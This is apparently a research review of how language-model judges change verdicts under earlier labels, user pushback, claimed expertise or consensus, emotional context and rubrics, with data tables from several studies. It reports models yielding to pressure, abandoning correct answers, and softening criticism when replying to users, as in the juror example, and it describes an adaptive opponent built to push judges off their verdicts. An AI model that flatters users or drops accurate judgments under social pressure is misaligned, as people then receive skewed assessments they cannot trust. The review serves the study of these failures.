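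The model also gave too much weight to opposing advice. If its initial confidence in an answer is *p* and the adviser's accuracy is *a*, then under Bayes' rule its confidence after opposing advice should be

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If the model's confidence is 0.80 and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the result is 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

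| Accuracy of opposing adviser | Confidence above which Bayes' rule keeps the answer | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma often followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss. Across all accuracy levels, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as much after supporting advice.

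Part of this asymmetry may arise because confidence can't exceed 1. A model that started with a confidence of 0.80 and treated all 70%-accurate advice as 90% accurate would overreact to opposing advice by a factor of 2.9 but to supporting advice by a factor of only 1.7. Gemma's reaction to supporting advice was closer to the rule than that, so this limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

The two biases work against each other when a model sees both its own answer and opposing advice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see that answer, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o changed its answer 83.8% and 87.9% of the time, respectively, so seeing it made little difference. The models in this study, which also included Gemma 3 27B and o1-preview, are all old. The experiment did not test the added social pressure of a user disagreeing.

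If judges behave in the same way, asking for an overall choice and a criterion verdict in one conversation will distort the gap between the two. A judge that has just preferred a reply may be more likely to find that it meets the criterion.

### When an earlier verdict is evidence

A judge should move towards an earlier verdict if that verdict is likely to be right and rests on something the judge doesn't already know. How far it should move also depends on how certain it already is. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the judge's, reports that a piece of work has failed. By Bayes' rule, a judge that was 99% sure the work had passed should still be about 92% sure, while one that was 80% sure should drop to about 31% and change its verdict. Deferring to an expert is therefore reasonable in many close cases, but much less so when the judge has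 checked the work directly, for example by counting every row in a 200-row table.

It can be hard to tell whether a prior label is worth following, as with the compliance messages. An older classifier had labelled the full set of 441 messages, getting 222 wrong and 219 right. Without seeing a label, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the 222 and 167 of the 219, or 48.8% overall. The classifier's accuracy was 49.7%, so its labels were about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgments, and GPT-4.1 had no obvious reason to ignore them.

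But the labels may not have added much either. GPT-4.1 independently gave the same wrong label to 65.8% of the messages the classifier got wrong, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears. Kapetanovic and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so they could measure how much wrong labels hurt but not how much correct ones would have helped.

Consistency is a further reason to follow recorded decisions about past cases. If a company has used its discretion to refund one customer, it has some reason to refund another in nearly the same position. So it makes sense that recorded decisions had much more influence when they concerned near-copies of the new case. It is a problem, however, that the models also followed decisions that contradicted the policy.

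Past cases can improve accuracy when their recorded decisions are right. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek 24 cases that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. It was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with past cases whose recorded decisions were correct, and 81.2% when those decisions were wrong. With so few cases, the difference between correct and wrong records could be due to chance, but wrong records did not visibly reduce accuracy in this test.

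One way to keep the benefit is to have a second model decide each past case again before the judge sees it. When a random quarter of the stored decisions were wrong, new decisions shifted by 18.3 points in the wrong direction. The shift was 40.2 points when Yao and colleagues placed the same share of errors in the cases most likely to come up. Having a second model check the decisions kept the shift to at most 9.8 points in both tests. However, the check missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which also counted the second model's own errors.

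Studies that show judges only false verdicts can't establish whether earlier verdicts do more harm than good. Suppose that showing a correct earlier verdict raises accuracy by *g* points and showing a wrong one lowers it by *h*. If a share *q* of the earlier verdicts are correct, the overall change is

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*h*.

With *g* = 5 and *h* = 8 (invented figures), earlier verdicts would help only if more than about 62% of them were correct.

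## Does pushback from a user change a judge's verdict?

Pushback often changes a judge's verdict. When early-2026 judges give yes-or-no verdicts on hard items, a single challenge changes between a seventh and a third of them, depending on the kind of challenge. Persistent challenges change more. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user says and on whether the first verdict was right. Disagreement, claimed authority and claimed consensus count as sycophantic pressure when they invite the model to yield without adding evidence. But a judge should change its verdict when a user's argument points out something it overlooked.

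Most judges return one verdict and receive no pushback, but that may change. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives the example of an automated moderation appeal, where the person affected, or a model acting for them, argues against the judge's decision.

### The same argument in two settings

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models accept a counterargument more readily when it comes from a user than when they compare two answers. Eight models, all now old, first answered multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. For each answer, the researchers picked a conflicting answer from another model, along with its reasoning. In one setting, the model received this text as the user's next message, with a request to assess it and give a final answer. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single message and chose the more accurate one.

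In about half the cases, the model's first answer was right and the counterargument was wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the counterargument.

| Model | Wrong, from user | Wrong, side by side | Correct, from user | Correct, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
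| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

On average, models accepted 56.1% of counterarguments when they came from a user and 43.6% when they were presented side by side. GPT-4o mini was the only model that accepted more of them side by side.

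The argument is identical in both settings, so its quality can't explain the difference. The user also applies little pressure, since they never claim to agree with the argument. But the settings differ in more than who is speaking. Being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. In the conversation, the first answer also appears as the model's own, which should make the model less likely to change it, judging by Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with visible and hidden answers.

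Yielding more often to a user did little harm to accuracy in this test, because the models accepted more correct counterarguments as well as more wrong ones. Kim and Khashabi subtract the share of correct answers that a model abandons from the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The result is 0 for a model that never changes its answer or always does. It averaged 21.1 points when the counterargument came from a user and 24.6 when the answer and counterargument were presented side by side. If exactly half of the first answers were right, the final accuracies would be about 61% and 62%. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout account for the whole gap between the two settings. The other six models distinguished good counterarguments from bad ones about equally well in both, though most of them changed their answers more readily for a user.

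Adding reasoning made counterarguments more persuasive, even when they were wrong. Models abandoned 16.4% of their correct answers when the user's message gave only the conflicting answer, 34.3% when it included half of the other model's reasoning, and 45.2% when it included all of it. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose by slightly more percentage points, from 31.7% to 66.4%. The models were responding to more than length. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the arguments in 319 cases, and on average the successful counterarguments scored higher than the model's original reasoning, while the unsuccessful ones scored lower.

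Models abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers when the user wrote "The answer should be C", the most effective message. This casual message contained no reasoning and gave no more information about the question than the formal message that stated only an answer. Its wording may matter because it sounds like a teacher's correction, or even an instruction to answer C. The formal message also included a reminder to consider the earlier analysis, which the casual one lacked.

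### From mild doubt to a persistent opponent

*Jagged Judges*, from researchers at Meta, tests nine models as judges under several kinds of pressure. All nine now have successors. The models judged whether responses were safe, whether texts were toxic or AI-generated, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. They gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 5. A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

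The researchers first measured how often verdicts changed without pressure. They repeated the same prompt, added a random string that the judge was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these three tests, between 2% and 9% of a judge's verdicts changed.

They then challenged the verdicts in four ways. For mild doubt, the user asked whether the judge was sure and told it to reconsider. For a counterargument, the user gave a reason for the opposite verdict, and for claimed expertise, the user attributed such a reason to a specialist with 15 years of experience. For claimed consensus, the user said that three independent reviewers all disagreed, and gave an argument from each. The user repeated the challenge for ten turns. In two other tests, the challenge changed from turn to turn. One test cycled through the four types, and in the other, a second model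 read the conversation and wrote each challenge to target the judge's latest reasons.

| Pressure | Yes or no, one turn | Yes or no, ten turns | 1 to 5, one turn | 1 to 5, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
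| All four in rotation | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive opponent | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Attributing an argument to an expert added only about 2 points to its effect on yes-or-no verdicts. Claiming a consensus had a much larger effect, but it also came with three arguments instead of one. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that the extra reasoning could account for part of the increase, so the experiment doesn't show how much the number of people who disagree affects a judge's verdict. A version in which one user gives all three arguments would separate the two effects.

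The paper's headline figure for the adaptive opponent, 62% to 91% depending on the task, is higher than the figures in the table because the paper counts a verdict as changed if any of three opposing models changed it, each in a separate conversation.

Verdicts were much less stable on some tasks than on others. When the user claimed consensus, judges changed 25% of their yes-or-no verdicts on toxicity, 29% to 44% on the three safety datasets, 54% on hedging, 69% on refusal and 71% on whether text was AI-generated. Even mild doubt changed 41% of the verdicts on AI-generated text, where a judge has little evidence except style.

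The researchers chose borderline items for most of these tasks. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, claimed consensus changed 16.3% of verdicts, compared with 29.0% on the borderline items, and mild doubt changed 19.6%, compared with 28.0%. The adaptive opponent was as effective on the ordinary sample as on the borderline one. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on items that human annotators disagreed about, so some of the instability reflects ambiguity in the items.

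### Judges that are steady until someone objects

A judge that gives the same verdict every time it is asked can still often change it when a user pushes back. The next table shows how often each judge changed its verdicts on simple repetition and how often it changed them under pressure, averaged over all six kinds of pressure.

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on repetition | Changed under pressure |
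|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 1.1% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 2.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 57.8% |

If anything, the judges whose verdicts varied least across repeated runs yielded more to pushback. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.7, although nine judges are too few to establish a general rule. Reasoning may explain much of this pattern. The three judges that reasoned before answering yielded least, and Grok-4.1 changed about half as many verdicts with reasoning as without. Reasoning may also make a judge's verdicts vary more between runs, since the judge can reason differently about a borderline case each time.

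Comparing items instead of judges gives the opposite result. A judge tends to change its verdict under pushback on the same items where its verdict varies when it is simply asked again. Disagreement among the nine judges before any pushback predicts these changes even better.

The repetition test uses fresh conversations, so it is an imperfect baseline for a follow-up message. Temkit's experiments showed that earlier turns can shift a verdict even when nobody disagrees with it. A neutral follow-up, such as asking the judge to restate its verdict, would show how much of the change comes from the objection itself.

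### Revising and yielding

A judge that never changes its verdict is also faulty, because it will keep every mistake that a user points out. *Jagged Judges* reports that 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were from a right verdict to a wrong one, as were 70% under the adaptive opponent. The paper concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. But the share of changes that go from right to wrong depends heavily on how often the judge was right to begin with, as with the notes in Brown and colleagues' test.

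Suppose a judge is right on a share *p* of items, abandons a share *a* of its right verdicts under pushback, and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The share of changes that do harm is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*],

and the change in accuracy is (1 − *p*)*c* − *pa*.

In Kim and Khashabi's results, a full argument from a user changed right answers to wrong ones at an average rate of *a* = 0.452 and wrong answers to right ones at *c* = 0.664. If half of the first answers are right, these rates make about 41% of the changes harmful and raise accuracy by 11 points. If three quarters are right, they make 67% of the changes harmful and lower accuracy by 17 points. When most changes are harmful, challenging every verdict makes the judge less accurate. This doesn't show that the judge can't tell good objections from bad ones, because most of its first verdicts may have been right.

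If three quarters of the first answers are right, the same calculation gives a loss of about 9 points in the side-by-side setting. The setting therefore matters more for an accurate judge than Kim and Khashabi's evenly balanced test suggests. Someone with a serious objection would do better to put both positions to the judge in a new conversation, as Kim and Khashabi also recommend.

Newer models differ in how well they resist false assertions while still accepting corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images and adjusted for answers that changed without any assertion from the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted the fewest false assertions but also the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 accepted about as few false assertions but many more corrections, a difference that a single rate of changed answers would hide.

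An objection with no content can still be useful if it prompts the model to check its work. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between corrections and new errors depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. A model that must answer at once, without reasoning first, has little to go on except the user's doubt.

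### Facts, puzzles and personal choices

Models yield to pushback far more often on some kinds of question than on others. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user push a wrong answer, or a stance on an open question, for three turns. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok-4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched off. The table shows how often models that didn't endorse the user's position in their first reply ended up endorsing it.

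| Type of question | Endorsed the user's position |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles, one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles, four or more clues needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

On the puzzles, which have right answers, most of the yielding came from models that had no reliable answer and followed a user who sounded certain, rather than from models abandoning something they knew. The easy and hard versions use the same puzzle and clues but ask different questions, which makes the user's claim easier or harder to refute. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on those they could not. With reasoning at maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave in on them.

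Personal choices are harder to interpret because the user's position isn't wrong. Someone who says three times that they want a particular option has told the model what they want, so supporting them may be reasonable. The models differed widely, from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed around 90%.

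How the user argued made very little difference. Repeating the position worked slightly better than adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal. 84% of the final endorsements first appeared after the first push. Yang and colleagues kept the sentence that pushed the answer the same and changed only what came before it, which may explain why they didn't find the large differences between wordings that Kim and Khashabi did.

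Judging a response can resemble either end of this range. It is easy to check whether a reply names a crisis line, while choosing the better of two replies is closer to an open question. If the same pattern holds for judges, a user's disagreement should move overall choices more than verdicts on single criteria, and so change the gap between them. The evidence from *Jagged Judges* is mixed. The least stable task was detecting AI-generated text, which a judge can hardly verify. But verdicts on whether a response refuses a request were almost as unstable under claimed consensus, even though a judge can usually see a refusal in the text.

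### What a model concludes and what it tells the user

A user can influence a judgment without objecting to anything. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared how models assess a person's conduct with how they reply to that person. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model first commented on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were someone else, then received the same post in a separate conversation as a message from the user.

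In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was cruel to him in college, says nothing, and pushes the jury towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical as an outside evaluator, but when replying to the juror, it wrote that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

All seven models, which are now old, were more critical as evaluators than when replying to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies no longer faulted the narrator in 27.7% of the posts where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The share was 40.6% for GPT-5 and 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4.0% or less for these three models.

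However, the evaluator was also explicitly asked to comment on the narrator's conduct, while the replying model received only the post. A reply that offers sympathy without judgment counts as not finding fault, even if the model would have found fault when asked. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the model interpreted its task. Adding the same request to both versions would test this. Either way, the model has a standard that it applies on request but often leaves out of its reply.

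Telling the model about the user's mood widened the gap. On average across the models, the share of withheld criticism rose by 12.9 points when the user had been lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed as evaluators rarely switched to full agreement. When the user was in a negative mood, these models more often avoided taking a position.

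*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar gap for facts. Models objected to a false statement less often when answering a user's question than when the user asked them to verify the statement. They also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

### A direction linked to yielding

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for signs of yielding inside eight small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They asked the models trivia questions, objected to their answers, and calculated a direction for yielding much as Huang and colleagues did for rubric criteria. For this they used questions where a model kept its correct answer under some objections and gave a wrong one under others. They required the direction to reach an AUC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the calculation.

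No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer met this standard. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.710. With the direction removed, Qwen2.5-7B changed 13.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 17.8% before, a drop of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). Removing it from Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable effect.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is some evidence that this direction contributes to yielding, but almost three quarters of the yielding remained. Aamir and Bin Adil's preregistered plan also included the same test on Qwen2.5-14B, which they postponed to save money. The cases they compared also differed in the kind of objection the model received, so the direction may partly encode the objection's wording. Directions calculated separately for each kind of objection were broadly similar, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation.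 The language model that graded the answers disagreed with a human reading on 19% of a sample.

Aamir and Bin Adil also report that larger models correct wrong answers under pushback about as often as they abandon correct ones. The evidence for this is weaker than for the result on yielding, because they had kept only questions that a model answered correctly according to a text-matching program. The "wrong" first answers were therefore ones that the program marked correct and the grading model marked wrong. Some of the apparent corrections may be correct answers that the grading model marked wrong by mistake the first time.

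Suppressing such a direction in a judge could also make it worse at accepting valid objections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that yielding to a user and learning from new information rely on partly overlapping components. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same problem. It compares follow-ups in which the user merely insists that an answer is wrong with follow-ups in which the user supplies evidence, such as a reference note naming the real composer of a concerto. Aamir and Bin Adil's removal test covered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the altered Qwen2.5-7B would still accept the reference note.

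## Does naming the criterion in the prompt close the gap?

Naming the criterion closes most of the gap when a person has written criteria for the particular request. General criteria and criteria the judge writes itself close much less of it. DistressBench can't settle the question because, when it showed models a clinician's criterion, it asked which reply satisfied the criterion, not which was better.

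### The same pairs with and without a rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each labeled with the response that people preferred. Judges chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves from the user's request, or with one written by people.

Each human rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the questions they agreed on. The annotators saw the request but not the responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred response. The table shows how often each judge chose the response people had preferred.

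| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric | Human over own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

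Zhang and colleagues report a "27% accuracy gap" between the two kinds of rubric. The gap is in percentage points and averages 26.4 over the seven judges. (The paper lists 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the accuracies it reports for that model give 28.3.) Human rubrics raise average accuracy from 56.2% to 82.6%, a relative increase of almost half. Compared with no rubric, the gain is 32 points.

A judge's own rubric helps much less. It added 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3.5 on average for the other six judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the same pairs with its own rubric (60.3%) than without one (61.1%). Newer models have since replaced most of these judges.

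Comparing the two kinds of rubric gives the cleanest test because only the criteria change. The judge goes through a checklist item by item in both conditions, so more careful work can't explain the 26-point difference. Reversing the human criteria, as other researchers did with HealthBench, would further test whether the judges follow them.

The size of the gain depends on how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if judges' reasoning about it contained several errors, or if the rejected response looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one. This selection explains how DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini could do worse than chance without a rubric. Judges make fewer mistakes on ordinary pairs, so a rubric has fewer to correct.

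The selection also shows that a general warning can achieve little if it doesn't specify what the user needs. The prompt without a rubric included an instruction not to be influenced by response length, and judges still averaged 50.4%.

### How a judge's own rubric reverses a verdict

In one pair, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Response A asks for the missing interest rate and calculates nothing. Response B assumes a rate of 3% and gives a figure.

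Under the human rubric, a response should point out that the interest rate and compounding frequency are missing, avoid a specific calculation from guessed values, and ask the user for the missing information. Response A meets all three requirements, and Response B fails by guessing a rate, so the judge should choose A.

The model-written rubric instead checks whether the arithmetic is correct given the response's assumptions. Response A fails because it contains no arithmetic, while Response B passes, so the verdict reverses.

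The answer here depends heavily on the guess. With yearly compounding, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the deposits alone would total 3.6 million. Some users would still prefer a calculation with a clearly stated assumption to a question, so the human standard isn't the only defensible one.

In this example, the judge can easily detect that B assumed a rate and A asked for one, but its own rubric doesn't include that difference as a criterion. A rubric that did would be enough to correct the verdict, without a more skilled judge.

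The results by type of request fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Type of request | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| General conversation | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

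The gain is smallest where the request states what the response must do, since the judge can copy those requirements into its rubric. It is largest for safety, where the right response is often a refusal, which would fail every item of a rubric that only restates the harmful request. However, the 25.3% may partly reflect the particular prompt. There are only about 80 safety pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.0% on them with its own rubrics in the test by Sun and colleagues.

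### Missing criteria and surplus ones

The judges' rubrics leave out many of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered 26% to 54% of the human items. Of the generated items, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but an unmatched item can still be reasonable, as with the lists that models wrote for legal work.

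Omissions don't seem to explain the whole difference. When Gemini 3 Flash received two items drawn at random from the human rubric, its accuracy was 75.4%. With a full rubric it generated itself, its accuracy was 58.0%, although the method it used recovers almost half of the human items on average. That method also produces about 15 items per request, 11 of which match no human item. These extra items probably dilute the important ones or favor the wrong response. Alternatively, the recovered items may mostly be obvious ones that both responses satisfy.

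Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric made almost no difference either.

To find out how much of the problem lies with the rubric and how much with the judge, the researchers asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric.

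| Evaluator | Human rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric matters about four times as much as changing the evaluator. People applying Gemini's criteria also choose the wrong response in about two out of five pairs. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so it can't show how much they rely on one.

With a human rubric, people still did 9 points better than Gemini, although the difference is uncertain with only 100 pairs. In some of its remaining errors, Gemini recognised a criterion named in the prompt but didn't use it. In one example, the rubric required a complete function that the user could paste into a program. Gemini wrote that Response B failed this requirement, then chose B because it explained the problem better.

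Other remaining errors may come from the rubric. In a pair about drinking water, both responses met every item, and the judge chose between them using a criterion the rubric didn't include. The judge did not go against the rubric, because the rubric didn't determine a winner. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of failure with one example each but don't report how common each is.

### General criteria and detailed descriptions

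Earlier work had suggested that criteria in the prompt hardly matter. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared increasingly detailed prompts on eight datasets with human scores. The first prompt asked only for a rating of the response's quality. The second named a criterion, such as "logicality", without explaining it. The third also defined the criterion and described each score. For example, a 1 for logicality meant a story full of absurd things. The table shows the correlation with human scores, averaged over all criteria.

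| Judge | Quality in general | Criterion named | Criterion and scores described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by 0.037 on average, and describing it added another 0.017. The description made no difference for GPT-4 Turbo. It helped the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and made Phi-3 worse.

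Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, can predict human scores without any instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues used it in place of the model's rating. For Mistral, perplexity's correlation with human scores was 0.324, higher than with any of the prompts. The model may therefore be rating how much a text resembles its training data, whichever criterion the prompt names.

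These small gains are compatible with the large ones on RubricBench. A definition of coherence applies to every summary and probably adds little to the standard GPT-4 Turbo would use anyway, whereas a criterion such as "asks for the missing interest rate" applies to one request and adds something the judge might otherwise miss. Descriptions also helped more on datasets with less familiar standards. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.273 with the criterion named and 0.340 with the description. On replies in conversation, it rose only from 0.421 to 0.426, and the description added nothing.

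The same reasoning may explain why Cao and colleagues gained only 1 to 3 points by listing heavily weighted attributes in the prompt, since they used one list for a whole dataset rather than one for each request.

### More detail can make a judge steadier without making it right

A detailed prompt may also affect how consistently a judge scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, using a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats an exam result as depending on the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and estimates the two separately. The study treats the text being judged as the student and each wording of the judge's prompt as a question.

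The method assumes that text *j* has a hidden quality *θ*ⱼ. The probability that the judge gives it a score of at least *k* under wording *p* is

Pr(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*ₚ(*θ*ⱼ − *β*ₚₖ)]).

The threshold *β*ₚₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, and *α*ₚ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. If a text's quality is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and *α*ₚ is 2, the probability of scoring *k* or more is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%.

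Choi and colleagues gave seven judges, all from 2025 or earlier, four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For each version, they calculated how widely the estimated quality varied among texts with the same score. They divided the standard deviation of these figures by their mean. A result of 0.10 means the spread typically differs by about a tenth between versions, and they treat anything below that as acceptable.

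More detailed instructions usually made judges steadier. On conversational replies, the average over five criteria fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 0.29 to 0.28 for Llama 4 Scout.

The paper reports a further improvement from asking judges to reason step by step, but its results are mixed. Reasoning lowered the average for four judges, including Llama 4 Maverick (from 0.16 to 0.06), and raised it for the other three, including GPT-4o-mini (from 0.15 to 0.33).

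Neither change much improved a second measure, marginal reliability, which is the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. Changing the scale from three points to five improved it more.

The test of detailed instructions did not compare the new scores with human scores. More detail can reduce variation in how a judge reads its instructions without bringing its verdicts closer to human judgment, since the judge could be consistently applying a clear but mistaken standard. These results therefore don't conflict with the small gains in *Evaluating the Evaluator*.

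### Scoring with checklists and quotations

Three methods go further than naming a criterion, and each also learns from human scores or choices. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, which scores one text at a time against a general rubric.

First, a language model converts the rubric into a checklist, with rules about what evidence each item requires. The researchers then use the same checklist for every text, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time.

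Next, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites passages from the text. A program checks whether this evidence satisfies the rules. If four items on organisation receive 2, 1, 2 and 0, the text scores 5 out of 8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4.

Finally, a statistical model learns from 200 human-scored texts how to combine such scores into one. It also adjusts the results to match the distribution of human scores, which corrects for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

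Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. The second column gives results for the judge's direct scores after the same statistical adjustment.

| Task | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | RULERS without citations | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
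| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

RULERS improves on the direct score in every row, though a third to more than half of the improvement comes from adjustment alone. Part of the rest comes not from better judging but from the checklist giving the statistical model several numbers instead of one, which it can weight to match human priorities.

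The citations contribute between 0.02 and 0.05. The standard errors are about as large, but the change has the same sign in all four tasks. The main benefit of the citations may be that a person can check them. RULERS also did better than the other methods in most tests with GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but not when the Llama models judged summaries. All four judges are old, and a new task requires new human scores.

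### Comparing the responses on each criterion

Listing criteria can make a judge less accurate at choosing between two responses if it scores each response separately. *CriterAlign* shows this on 3,785 pairs of coding answers, where the judge had to predict which answer people preferred or whether they considered the two equal. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, a single overall verdict was right 60.4% of the time. Five earlier methods that generate criteria and score each response on them were right 48.1% to 55.0% of the time.

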